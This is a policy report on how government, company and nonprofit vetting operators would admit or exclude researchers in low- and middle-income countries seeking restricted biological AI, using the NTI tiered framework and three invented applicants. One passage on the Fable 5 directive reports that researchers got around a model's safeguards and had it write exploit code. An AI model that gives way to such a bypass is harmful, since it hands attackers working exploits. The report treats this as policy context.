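# How the choice of vetting operator affects access to biological AI for researchers in low- and middle-income countries

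## What vetting for biological AI asks of a researcher

Biological AI covers both AI models trained on biological data, such as protein and genome sequences, and general-purpose models, like those behind chatbots, that can give expert help in biology. Scientists use both to develop medicines and vaccines. Because some of these systems could also help someone build a biological weapon, several developers give full access only to vetted researchers. The vetting operator is the government, company, or nonprofit or international body that decides whether a researcher may use a restricted system. A scientist in a low- or middle-income country (LMIC, a country below the World Bank's high-income threshold) may have a good reason to use a tool but lack the affiliation with a recognised institution, the clearance or the documents that a particular operator requires.

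### Why developers restrict some biological AI

A tool that predicts how deadly an emerging virus is, or how readily it spreads, helps people who design vaccines. The same predictions could guide someone who wants to make a more harmful variant, as Carter and Butchello point out in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit security organisation. In 2026, scientists showed that AI models can design entirely new viruses, although these infect bacteria, not people (RAND, *Biosecurity in the AI Era*, 2026).

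General-purpose models are also a worry because they can answer questions that would otherwise need a specialist. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an OpenAI model scored about 61% on a hard test of virology knowledge, against an expert baseline of 21.6%. The score comes from a version with its biological filters switched off and excludes questions the model refused, so it measures the model's knowledge rather than what an ordinary user can obtain. NTI expects specialised biological tools to become much easier for non-experts to use as they converge with general-purpose models.

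It is less clear how much any of this helps a novice in the laboratory. Researchers at SecureBio and RAND studied transcripts from a 2025 laboratory trial and found that language models frequently gave participants wrong advice, according to a summary in Homeland Security Newswire's *Recent stories*. The trial predates the models of 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites controlled studies and benchmarks which suggest that AI helps substantially more with weapons development than the internet alone, but says larger studies are needed to confirm this.

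Few specialised tools are still restricted to approved users. Google DeepMind limits AlphaProteo, its protein-design system, to selected researchers, but many comparable tools are free to download. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having high misuse potential, and 61.5% of that group were fully open source. Another study found safeguards of any kind in only 3% of 375 tools. Biologists therefore currently have to go through a vetting operator for only a small share of the available tools, though that share includes some of the most capable.

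Managed access is the practice of giving a tool only to users who meet stated conditions, with stricter conditions for riskier tools. Life scientists already know it from databases such as GISAID, where laboratories share influenza genomes and users must register with an institutional email address. The practice is newer and less consistent in AI. *BioTIER* (2026), a test set for judging which biology questions a model should refuse, notes that neighbouring fields verify users by institutional affiliation but that nobody has done so systematically for AI biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) lists the lack of a binding verification regime for model access as a regulatory gap, which leaves operators largely free to choose their own criteria for vetting users.

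### Four risk levels and two ways in

The NTI framework, published in January 2026, is a detailed proposal for what those tests should be. Carter and Butchello drew on six case-study interviews, 15 other interviews and a workshop in September 2025. The participants they name work at institutions in North America and Europe, and none is listed with an affiliation in an LMIC. The framework is meant for tools trained on biological data, so applying it to a general-purpose chatbot extends it beyond its intended scope. Carter and Butchello offer it as guidance that developers should adapt, and no developer has to follow it.

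The framework has four risk levels, each with an example:

- Level 1 (very low): a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other proteins or with small molecules.
- Level 2 (low): a broad model trained on many kinds of protein or genome sequence, whose outputs nobody has validated in the laboratory.
- Level 3 (medium): a model that designs variants of adeno-associated virus, a common carrier for gene therapy, to escape existing immunity, and that is unlikely to work for other viruses.
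- Level 4 (high): a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with new experimental data on how different variants behave.

A tool moves up the scale if it rests on new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across a wide range of organisms. There is no numerical cut-off, and Carter and Butchello concede that best practices for assigning levels do not yet exist, so two operators could assign the same tool to different levels and ask the same researcher for different documents.

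The second variable is how the researcher gets to use the tool. Some researchers download the full model, including its code, training data and weights (the parameters learned in training). Anyone with the full model and enough computing power can run it, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. With hosted access, the model stays on the host's computers and the researcher sends it requests through an application programming interface (API), a channel between programs. The host can then monitor the pattern of requests, screen them for dangerous pathogens, and follow up on or refuse suspicious ones.

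### The checks

Carter and Butchello describe three sets of checks that accumulate as the risk rises. They can be called the affiliation check, the standing check and the project check.

The affiliation check establishes that the applicant is what the framework calls an identifiable, legitimate user. The operator runs an automated check on an email address or telephone number, then looks for a tie to an institution or group with a legitimate interest in biological AI. Signs of such a tie include an institutional email address, membership of a relevant group, a reasonable explanation of the affiliation and, if the operator does not know the institution, a website or other public material about it.

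For the standing check, the operator confirms identity with more certainty, by phone, video call or government-issued ID. It also looks for evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community: publications, conference participation, an entry in ORCID (a registry that gives researchers a lasting identifier), or an employer with a relevant public mission. If none of these gives enough assurance, the operator may accept a reasonable explanation. The applicant should also complete a training module on preventing misuse, if one exists.

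The project check covers the work rather than the person. The operator looks at grant or other funding documents and at signs that an institution supports or oversees the project, and may contact a second person at the institution who knows the plans. The list for this check does not include a "reasonable explanation" as a substitute for missing evidence.

Combining the checks with the two ways in gives the following scheme.

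| Risk level of the tool | To download the full model | To use it through a hosted interface |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | No check | No check |
| 2 (low) | Affiliation | No check |
| 3 (medium) | Affiliation and standing | Affiliation |
| 4 (high) | Affiliation, standing and project | Affiliation and standing |

From level 2 upwards, a researcher needs one level less proof to use a hosted model than to download it. Querying a level 4 model requires the same evidence as downloading a level 3 model, and anyone can use a level 2 model through an API, although downloading it requires an affiliation. The reasoning is that a host needs less assurance before granting access because it can monitor how the model is used.

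Carter and Butchello say hosting is fairer as well as more secure. Open weights are of little use to a laboratory without the computers to run them or the staff to set them up, while a hosted tool supplies the computing and requires less skill. But reviewers and other researchers may need the code, data and weights to reproduce a result or build on a model, and Carter and Butchello want operators to accept those needs as legitimate reasons for fuller access wherever possible. Some APIs partly make up for the limited access by letting users fine-tune a model on their own data. Users of hosted tools also lose some privacy to monitoring, which a few participants in the project suggested connecting to law enforcement where warranted.

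How demanding the vetting is depends a good deal on how an operator reads the framework's lists. The framework calls the items for the standing check "options", but it calls those for the affiliation check "items to verify" and doesn't state whether one is enough. Since the affiliation items include both an institutional email address and a mere explanation, the natural reading is that either is enough. Carter and Butchello add that their examples are not prescriptive and that decisions rest on good-faith judgement. An operator who made every item compulsory would be running a much harsher system under the same name.

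### The operator's four tasks

Vetting consists of four tasks: setting the criteria, checking the evidence, deciding, and hearing appeals. One body may do all of them, or several may share them.

Genomics has the most developed example of such a division. *Registered access* (Dyke, Linden and colleagues, 2018) describes a scheme for sharing genetic data that separates authentication (the user proves who they are), attestation (the user meets the requirements and accepts the terms) and authorization (the user receives permission). The scheme admits people based on their role as genuine researchers or clinicians, whereas in the older controlled-access model a committee reviews each research plan. The biological AI framework's affiliation and standing checks resemble this role-based admission, and its project check resembles the committee's review.

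In a later version of the genomics system, researchers carry a digital passport. *Implementation of the GA4GH researcher ID specifications in the ELIXIR AAI* describes it as a collection of "visas", each recording a fact about the holder (their role, employer or data permissions) and signed by the body with authority over that fact. An AI company could in principle accept a visa as evidence and still decide for itself whether to grant access.

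A researcher's own institution can also do the checking by vouching for them, which means confirming their identity and purpose and accepting responsibility for them. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) gives research institutions this role for biological AI. Dyke and colleagues allow a looser form, in which a researcher whose institution has confirmed their status may vouch for the status of another researcher they know, and other registered users can see who vouched for whom. ELIXIR, the European life-science data network, lists both routes for its *Bona fide researcher service*, but the service's page marks the application form for vouching by a colleague as "coming soon".

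Appeals get the least attention. A legitimate user is someone with a lawful scientific reason to use a tool, whether or not they can prove it. Any operator will turn some of these users away, which is a wrongful refusal. GHGA, a German archive of human genome data, has guidelines for the committees that control its datasets. The guidelines cover the usual time for a decision, the possible outcomes (approval, refusal or revision) and how to appeal or submit a revised application after a refusal. Carter and Butchello ask for transparent and consistently applied criteria but describe no appeal step, so a refused researcher would depend on whatever the operator chose to provide.

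### Three kinds of operator

What makes a body the operator is that it takes the decision, whoever wrote the criteria or collected the documents.

A government operator is a ministry, a regulator or a state laboratory. At one US national laboratory that Carter and Butchello studied, the funders generally determine who should be vetted and the laboratory does the due diligence.

A company operator is a business that vets users of its own models or of other developers' models that it hosts. A trusted access programme is a company's own scheme for giving vetted users a less restricted model. For example, OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations that describe themselves and their proposed uses.

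Nonprofit and international operators include foundations, universities, research coalitions and intergovernmental bodies. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, has committed to a platform that gives broad and equitable access to its biological AI tools. Some arrangements involve more than one type of operator. For example, Microsoft worked with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a small international organisation, on tiered access to data and tools from a study of DNA-synthesis screening.

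### Three invented applicants

Carter and Butchello warn that measures of legitimacy often favour well-resourced, established institutions. Three hypothetical applicants show where the framework's checks would and would not stop a legitimate user.

- Applicant A is a virologist at a Nigerian state university who uses a personal email address. The university has no registered biosafety committee, the internal body that reviews work with hazardous organisms.
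- Applicant B is an independent bioinformatician at a community laboratory in Kenya, a shared workspace outside the universities. B has a national identity card but no employer.
- Applicant C is a scientist at a recognised Iranian university, with an institutional email address, publications and a funded project.

| Check | Applicant A | Applicant B | Applicant C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation | Passes on the university's website or an explanation | Passes if the operator counts the laboratory as a relevant group | Passes |
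| Standing | Passes | Identity card passes; scientific standing may rest on an explanation | Passes |
| Project | Passes with a grant or the university's support | Probably fails | Passes |

Applicant A could pass these checks despite using a personal email address, which removes only one sign of affiliation. For the standing check, an identity document or a video call would establish A's identity, and publications or the university's mission would establish A's scientific standing. The project check requires only institutional support or oversight, which a head of department could confirm, and does not mention a biosafety committee. DNA synthesis companies are stricter, and often request signed approval from an institutional biosafety officer for orders resembling pathogens or toxins. An operator that copied this rule would turn A away, and one that copied GISAID's rule on email addresses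 would reject A at the first step.

Applicant B's identity card clearly meets one requirement. The rest are at the operator's discretion. The operator must decide whether a community laboratory counts as an institution or group with a legitimate interest, and whether B's account of the work is reasonable. It might hesitate even without suspecting B of anything. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* places hobbyists and under-resourced laboratories that lack biosafety capacity in a "gray zone", where intent is benign or ambiguous but accidents are a concern. At the project check, B has no employer to support the project or confirm the plans, and may have no grant either.

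Hosted access makes the largest difference here. A hosted level 4 tool does not require the project check, so a flexible operator could let B query even the riskiest models, and B would lose only the right to download them. *BioTIER* recommends opening its middle category of hazardous questions to verified scientists "with institutional oversight", and under that rule B would probably not get even hosted access.

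Applicant C passes every check in the framework, which has no test of nationality or location. Carter and Butchello mention export controls only as a complication for people who share data and models across borders. But an operator would refuse C without reading the application if it were bound by another kind of rule, such as a sanctions law or a supported-country list (the countries where an AI company offers its service).

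## The case for government-run vetting and whom it excludes

Governments set most of the rules that would reject Applicant C's application without anyone reading it, and they also run the most thorough background checks that biologists undergo. No binding regime covers access to biological AI yet, so the evidence on how a government would screen applicants comes from related systems, mainly American ones: checks on people who handle dangerous pathogens, rules on classified information and genetic data, and an export control that briefly cut foreigners off from an AI model in June 2026.

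### What a state can do that other operators cannot

Feldman and colleagues give research institutions the main role in vetting, but reserve government vetting for models whose risks warrant direct federal oversight. A federal body would vet individual researchers, either alone or with universities and the companies that host the models. It could sit within the US Department of Energy or the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Hosts would continue to monitor use. The government could also keep a register of high-risk models and require vetting by law or as a condition of research funding or federal contracts.

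To save resources, federal officials could vet only researchers who want the riskiest models, and universities could still do the first review. Even so, Feldman and colleagues expect government-run vetting, which they consider the most rigorous of their options, to be the hardest to implement because it needs dedicated funding, infrastructure and lasting administrative capacity.

The main reason to accept that drawback is that government analysts can search police files and intelligence reports, which a company has no right to do. A company can check an applicant's publications and compare the name with published sanctions lists. FBI slides on the background check for pathogen work describe analysts searching criminal, immigration, national security and other databases. Such searches matter most when a hostile organisation has made sure that an applicant's papers are in order. Feldman and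 colleagues concede that their scheme, which relies on institutions, does not fully protect against a state that sets up a front institution. An intelligence agency is better placed than a software company to recognise one.

This advantage is smaller for researchers who have lived outside the United States. American databases probably hold a good deal about a scientist who has lived in Ohio for ten years and very little about a virologist who has never left Nigeria. A clean search is therefore weaker evidence about the virologist, and officials who know this may be tempted to refuse people simply because they can't learn much about them.

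A government can also require every provider in its territory to vet applicants. Under voluntary vetting, a refused applicant can go to a rival company, and a company that fears losing customers may hesitate to refuse anyone. Feldman and colleagues would address this by having providers share exclusion lists. A legislature can go further and punish people who evade vetting, as US pathogen law does. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, a barred person who knowingly possesses a listed pathogen faces up to ten years in prison, and anyone who transfers one to a person they have reason to believe is unregistered faces up to five. Such a law could not recall a model that people have already downloaded, or reach a developer with no presence in the country.

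The third advantage of government-run vetting is legal review. Feldman and colleagues leave appeals to whoever implements their scheme. But a statute can give a refused applicant published grounds, a deadline and a right to be heard, and a court can hold officials to them.

Government vetting could also make access fairer. A researcher at a small laboratory might find it easier to satisfy one government than every AI company separately, provided that one approval counted everywhere. Government laboratories may also be better able to afford careful review. Smaller organisations told Carter and Butchello that hosting fees, legal fees and staff time made managed access difficult, whereas interviewees at US national laboratories were confident that they had the computers, lawyers and staff. One interviewee wanted a person, rather than an automated check, to assess what applicants submit. Human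 review would help applicants with unusual careers, but it requires an operator that can pay for it.

### The security risk assessment for pathogen work

The Federal Select Agent Program, which the CDC and the US Department of Agriculture run, controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. It covers physical materials and has no authority over AI models. Feldman and colleagues nonetheless cite it as a working example of shared vetting, in which federal law defines who is ineligible and the laboratory decides who needs access.

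The Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Risk Assessments* sets out the procedure, which begins with the laboratory rather than the scientist:

1. The laboratory's responsible official, the person who answers for its compliance, submits the scientist's details to one of the two agencies as part of the laboratory's registration.
2. The agency issues an identifying number for the scientist.
3. The scientist completes an application form, and the responsible official reviews and signs it.
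4. The laboratory sends the form and two sets of fingerprints to the FBI.
5. FBI analysts search the databases and determine whether the scientist belongs to a category that the law bars.
6. The FBI reports the result to the agency, which grants or denies access.

Approval under the US Federal Select Agent Program lasts up to three years. According to the program's *FAQ*, a second laboratory can add an approved scientist to its registration without another assessment, so the American system already has the portability that would make government vetting attractive to small institutions. A laboratory can also request special handling of an application for good cause. One suggested reason is a short visit by a prominent researcher, which a little-known scientist from a small university would find harder to claim.

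The law bars "restricted persons", who include people under indictment for, or convicted of, a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, fugitives, unlawful drug users, people unlawfully in the United States, people whom a court or similar body has committed to a mental institution, and members of terrorist organisations. It also bars nationals of countries that the US government has designated as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are US citizens or permanent residents. Anyone who acts for, or under the direction or control of, the government of such a country is barred too. The program must deny access in all these cases, regardless of the scientist's record.

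As of August 2026 the designation covered three countries, Iran, Cuba and North Korea, all of them LMICs (NOTUS, *U.S. Removes Syria From State Sponsor of Terrorism List*). Syria had been on the list since 1979, until the State Department removed it on 24 August 2026 (Jackson and Pitas, 2026, *US removes Syria's designation as State Sponsor of Terrorism list*). Because the bar applies only while a designation is in effect, a Syrian virologist working in Texas on a visa became eligible for assessment that day. The rule tracks relations between governments, so an honest scientist from a designated country cannot become eligible by obtaining a document or changing their conduct.

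The program also assesses foreign nationals only if they are physically in the United States with a valid visa. This makes sense for pathogens, because scientists have to go to an American laboratory to get access to them, but a researcher in Lagos can query a hosted AI model from a desk. If the government applied the same rule to AI, it would exclude far more people than the previous requirement would. It would shut out almost every scientist working in an LMIC, including those from friendly countries who have spotless records, for a reason that has little to do with the risk.

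The program may also refuse people outside the fixed categories, for example if any federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects that a person is an agent of a foreign power or knowingly involved with a violent organisation. A refused scientist has 180 days to appeal in writing, stating the factual basis, but remains restricted during the appeal. This appeal process is more than the published AI proposals offer. But it will be hard to use if the suspicion rests on intelligence the scientist can't see, and an appeal on the facts would not help an Iranian whose nationality is not in dispute.

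### Clearances, genetic data and laboratory visits

A government could go further and require a security clearance (official permission to see classified information). Executive Order 12968, which has governed US clearances since 1995, reserves ordinary eligibility for US citizens. Researchers cannot apply on their own, because a government agency or contractor has to sponsor them. An agency with compelling reasons may give limited access to a foreign employee with special expertise, but only to information that the United States may release to that person's country, and only if investigators can examine the previous ten years of the person's life. These rules effectively exclude scientists employed by universities in LMICs.

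One of Carter and Butchello's case studies describes an even tighter arrangement. A US national laboratory built a detailed model of how epidemics would unfold in the United States, and its government sponsor restricted access to federal agencies. Laboratory staff run the scenarios that agencies request and present the results in briefings. No outside scientist uses the model. The staff found this arrangement easy to run because the sponsor's instructions were clear, but few journals will publish findings from a model that other researchers can't examine, so restrictions this tight also disadvantage researchers in the country that imposes them.

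The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's biomedical research, restricted access by location instead. From 4 April 2025 it stopped institutions in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from using its controlled-access data repositories, which hold sensitive human data such as genomes linked to health records. The rule was meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting Americans' personal data, so it is only an indirect guide to how NIH would treat an AI model that could help design a virus.

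The location test and the pathogen program's nationality test can produce opposite results for the same person, so the choice between them would affect which scientists could use a restricted model. The NIH country rule applies to a Kenyan employed by a university in Tehran but not to an Iranian citizen employed by a university in Kenya. Under the pathogen statute, the Iranian would be ineligible because of nationality, and the Kenyan's eligibility would depend on whether the job amounted to working under the control of the Iranian government.

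A third approach replaces the ban with extra scrutiny. Under the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors*, the Department of Energy must complete a background review before it admits citizens of certain countries to the non-public areas of those laboratories. The rule could directly affect access to biological AI, because one national laboratory in Carter and Butchello's study has systems that combine AI models with laboratory experiments, and outside users can work with them only on site and under supervision. With individual review, a scientist from a listed country can at least be judged on personal history, but the review may take longer than a visiting researcher can wait.

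### The Fable 5 directive

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

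Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the order as an instruction to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. The letter itself, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, instead required a licence before Anthropic could provide the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", under threat of civil and criminal penalties. Because the requirement applied at once and Anthropic held no licences, its immediate effect was the same as a suspension.

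Anthropic then switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it explained that it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The rule was aimed at foreigners, but the company had never collected the information needed to apply it only to them. To apply a nationality test to biological AI, a government would first have to make providers collect passports or similar documents from all their users, which would be an obstacle for researchers without them.

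The grounds appear to have concerned cybersecurity, and neither the government nor Anthropic mentioned biology. Lutnick's letter gave no specific reason. According to Anthropic, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested several less capable models and reported that they could find the same flaws. This is the restricted company's own assessment, and the government had published no detailed case to compare it with.

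The restrictions lasted eighteen days. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access to the model for a set of US organisations and continued to negotiate over its international partners. It also trained a new filter, which it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Users around the world regained access to Fable 5 the next day.

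The episode is limited evidence about vetting, because officials assessed no individual researcher and nobody has counted the scientists in LMICs who lost access or measured what they could not do. It does confirm that a government can bind a provider within hours. It also shows a weakness of hosted access, since Anthropic could turn off a hosted model for every user in the world in one evening. A laboratory with a downloaded copy of another model would have kept working.

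The Commerce Department's authority to do this is disputed. The law firm Mayer Brown, in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, notes that the department issued three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought it lacked this power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive cancelled. The lawsuit supports the claim that state decisions can be challenged in court, but a business with lawyers brought it, and a university researcher in Nairobi would find suing much harder.

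Anthropic argued that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair statutory process, but that this directive did not meet that standard. An anonymous biologist, writing in Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, feared that the company's warnings about biological risk would invite similar overreach in the life sciences. That is one critic's prediction, but the legal theory behind the directive could extend to a biological model because it did not depend on the kind of harm at issue.

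### Scientists who would not apply

Government-run vetting may exclude some researchers who never apply, as well as those it refuses. Several people whom Carter and Butchello interviewed raised questions of trust, warning that some international users and developers could find it difficult to take part if a US national laboratory or another US government body ran the platform. An interviewee from one of the case studies said that American organisations may be well equipped to operate such platforms, but that the platforms may not suit tools that developers intend to share widely abroad.

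Another interviewee said that some scientists may hesitate to give identifying information because they fear their research interests could make them targets of funding cuts or intimidation. Americans who study politically sensitive subjects could have this worry as well as foreign scientists.

These are the impressions of a few experts. Nobody has surveyed researchers in LMICs about whether they would avoid a US government platform, so the size of the effect is unknown. An operator's published refusal rate would not capture it, because researchers who never applied would not be counted. The rate might be low because the scheme deterred the applicants it would have refused.

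A government could reduce the deterrent by separating the vetting from the platform. Under Feldman and colleagues' proposal, the host monitors use and the federal body assesses the person, so officials would not need to see every query. If the monitoring were linked to law enforcement, as some participants in the NTI project suggested, cautious users would see much less separation between the platform and the government.

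### Vetting by a researcher's own government

One reply to these objections is that an LMIC government, rather than the American one, could assess its own researchers, and the country hosting the model could agree in advance to accept the result. A national authority would confirm the researcher's identity, search its own police and security records, and issue a signed statement. The host country would check the signature and grant access. This arrangement is called mutual recognition, and for biological AI it is still only an idea.

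Vetting by a researcher's own government avoids the problem of the United States having few records on them, because the records are in the country where they have lived. Researchers don't have to travel to the United States or get a visa. Nigerian officials are more likely than American ones to know that a Nigerian state university is genuine, even if it has no registered biosafety committee. A government can also look up a citizen who has no employer, whereas university vouching starts from the employer.

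Under mutual recognition arrangements, one country's customs service already gives easier treatment to traders whom another country has vetted. The United States has such an arrangement with Jordan, an LMIC, so US officials will sometimes rely on checks by a poorer country's officials. But customs officers can still open a container when it arrives, whereas no further inspection is possible once a researcher has downloaded a high-risk model. Mutual recognition of researcher vetting therefore fits hosted access better than full download.

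The first difficulty is capacity, because the authority would need searchable records, staff who understand biological research, secure storage for applicants' data and a way to hear appeals. Feldman and colleagues expect even the US government to find federal vetting hard to fund and sustain. A health ministry with a small budget would have to weigh the expense against vaccines and hospital staff. In countries that could not afford the scheme or did not consider it urgent, even scientists with excellent records would have no route to access. Neighbouring countries could share the cost of a single authority, but they would have to agree on whose records it could search.

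Political abuse is harder to fix with money. An official could refuse to sign a statement for a government critic, a member of a disfavoured minority or an epidemiologist who has contradicted official outbreak figures. The authority would also acquire a list of everyone in the country who wants advanced tools for studying pathogens. The fear of intimidation that Carter and Butchello's interviewee described could be stronger with government vetting than with a US platform, since a scientist's own government controls the university budget, the police and the passport office. No such schemes operate in biological AI, so there is no record of this abuse there, but their design would create the opportunity for it.

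Two safeguards would help. The home authority could certify only specific facts, such as identity and the absence of relevant convictions, and leave the decision to someone else. The digital visas used in genomics work this way. Applicants could also apply through a university or an independent body if their government refused to certify them. Both safeguards weaken the security case a little, because a government sometimes has good reasons for refusing that it cannot disclose.

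The host country would still decide whose certificates to accept. It would probably start with its allies, and states would probably argue over whom else to include, as they do over membership of export-control groups. This could leave out researchers like Applicant C. The rules of the US pathogen program make working under the control of the Iranian government a ground for exclusion, so an American host would be unlikely to trust a certificate from Tehran and might count it against the person who presented it.

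### The three applicants under government rules

The table shows how each rule would treat the three invented applicants if a government extended it to biological AI. None of the rules currently applies to biological AI, though the June directive did while it was in force.

| Rule | Applicant A, virologist in Nigeria | Applicant B, independent bioinformatician in Kenya | Applicant C, university scientist in Iran |
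|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogen program's rules, copied in full | Excluded by location | Excluded by location and lack of an employer | Excluded by nationality and location |
| The same rules, open to people abroad | Passes if the university can register and appoint a responsible official | Excluded by lack of an employer | Excluded by nationality |
| US security clearance | Excluded in practice | Excluded in practice | Excluded in practice |
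| NIH's country rule | Passes | Passes | Excluded by the university's location |
| Fable 5 directive | No access without a licence | No access without a licence | No access without a licence |
| Home-government vetting with mutual recognition | Passes if Nigeria runs a recognised scheme | May pass on personal records alone | Excluded unless the host country accepts Iranian vetting |

Applicant A has the most to gain from careful drafting of the rules. A's nationality causes no difficulty under the pathogen statute, and the personal email address would hardly matter because the agency takes fingerprints. The requirement to be in the United States would stop A, but a government could drop it for hosted models while keeping the records check. The lack of a biosafety committee could become a problem later if the agency expected an overseas university to meet the registration standards of an American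 pathogen laboratory.

Applicant B's access would depend on whether individuals may apply on their own behalf. The pathogen program accepts applications only through a registered laboratory, and a community laboratory would have difficulty registering. A Kenyan authority could instead confirm B's identity and criminal history directly, using B's identity card and police record. These records would provide little evidence of B's scientific competence or the purpose of the work, so a cautious host might still ask for more before giving B access to a level 4 tool.

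Applicant C's scientific record satisfies the NTI framework but would not affect C's eligibility under the American rules. C could become eligible under the pathogen statute by obtaining US permanent residence and no longer working for the Iranian government or under its control. Otherwise, C would have to wait for the United States to remove Iran from its list, as it did with Syria after 47 years.

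## The case for company-run vetting and whom it excludes

An AI company can change its access rules whenever it likes, though it cannot admit researchers whom sanctions law bars. OpenAI and Anthropic both widened access to their biology models during 2026. Their forms and announcements show fairly clearly what they ask of a researcher, but how they decide is harder to see because neither company appears to have published how many applications it has approved or refused, in total or by country.

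### What a company learns after approval

A company that hosts a model can keep assessing researchers after approving them. It could see, for example, that two months after approval a researcher had stopped asking about vaccines and started asking how to make a virus more dangerous. A police check might show that an applicant has no convictions, but it could not show this later change. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its most capable restricted model, users must by default let the company keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. OpenAI requires organisations in its Trusted Access for Biology Research programme to report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

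The best argument for company vetting concerns fairness as well as security. A company that can spot trouble early and cut off access the same day can take a chance on an applicant with little paperwork. A government has more reason to require complete paperwork if it checks someone once and then waits up to three years before checking again, as the US pathogen program may.

A company can also offer something between full access and refusal. Fable 5.1 is the public version of what was then Anthropic's top model. Its safeguards redirect requests about research biology to one of the company's Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. A scientist who fails the vetting, or never applies, can therefore still get help from a capable model.

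How much that scientist loses is uncertain. In Anthropic's own test of designing proteins that attach to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6%, which suggests a small gap. But Anthropic ran Opus 5.5 without safeguards in that test, so ordinary users may get less from it. An earlier restricted model, Mythos 5.1, produced working designs nearly half the time across 12 targets, compared with a typical rate of 10–15%. Two outside organisations checked the designs in the laboratory. One target was a protein from Nipah virus, which causes deadly outbreaks in Bangladesh and India, so a virologist in Dhaka would have a clear use for such a tool.

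Some benefits can reach scientists who have not been vetted. Anthropic had Mythos 5.1 rewrite parts of seven open-source biology models so that they ran up to 2.5 times faster with identical results. The company estimates that this cuts computing costs by 30–60% on some common analyses, and it plans to publish the changes. A laboratory with one old graphics card would gain more from them than a well-funded laboratory would.

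### Widening access without new law

OpenAI's first scheme, described in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, was for select institutions that already had service agreements with the company. Institutions requested an application from their account representative, so a university without a contract had no representative to ask. OpenAI acknowledged that its standard safeguards could cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

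In April 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model built for life-science research, as a preview for select enterprise customers. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* named Amgen, Moderna, the Allen Institute and Thermo Fisher Scientific as customers, all based in the United States. OpenAI later added a programme for people who build defences against outbreaks, such as early-warning systems and epidemic models. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* says the programme is open to "qualified applicants globally", including academic and nonprofit teams. OpenAI pays for participants' use of the model and helps them launch their projects.

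That is an expansion, though narrower than worldwide access to GPT-Rosalind. The global invitation covers defensive projects, and a separate offer to governments covers only selected US and allied partners. For other research, the general application form states no country limit but describes a limited release to eligible institutions. The partners whose work OpenAI describes in most detail are two American laboratories and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which has its headquarters in Oslo. The coalition's vaccine work may well help people in LMICs, but its access to the model does not give laboratories in Ethiopia or Bolivia access.

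Anthropic moved through similar stages in less than six months:

- In June 2026, Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners.
- In August, organisations could leave their details on a sign-up page, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos access*, and wait to hear whether they might be eligible.
- On 1 September, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program, but only US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at that point. A few days later IntuitionLabs, a vendor that blogs about AI in the life sciences, still described the programme as invite-only.
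- By late November, life-science researchers could apply to the programme themselves, and Anthropic's product page named no eligible or excluded countries.

The invitation-only stage was therefore over by November. It is unclear whether researchers outside the United States had begun to receive approvals. Anthropic developed the programme with the US government, and in September it said it was coordinating with the government to bring in more domestic and international partners. After the Fable 5 directive, the company had good reason to ask the government before adding them. A foreign scientist who applies to Anthropic may thus depend on decisions by both the company and officials the scientist never deals with.

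Companies can also reduce the number of people who need vetting. Anthropic says its revised biology safeguards interrupt harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine 85% less often than the safeguards it launched with Fable 5. A nurse or medical student in Lagos benefits from this without filling in a form. A research virologist benefits much less, because the 85% figure does not cover life sciences research and development.

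Approval is of little use to a laboratory that cannot pay, and few ministries could subsidise access as quickly as Anthropic has. Mythos 5.2 starts at $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, often part of a word). Anthropic has offered 10,000 subscription seats to scientists around the world for a year, with standard seats free and larger allowances at $15 a month. Researchers can also apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project.

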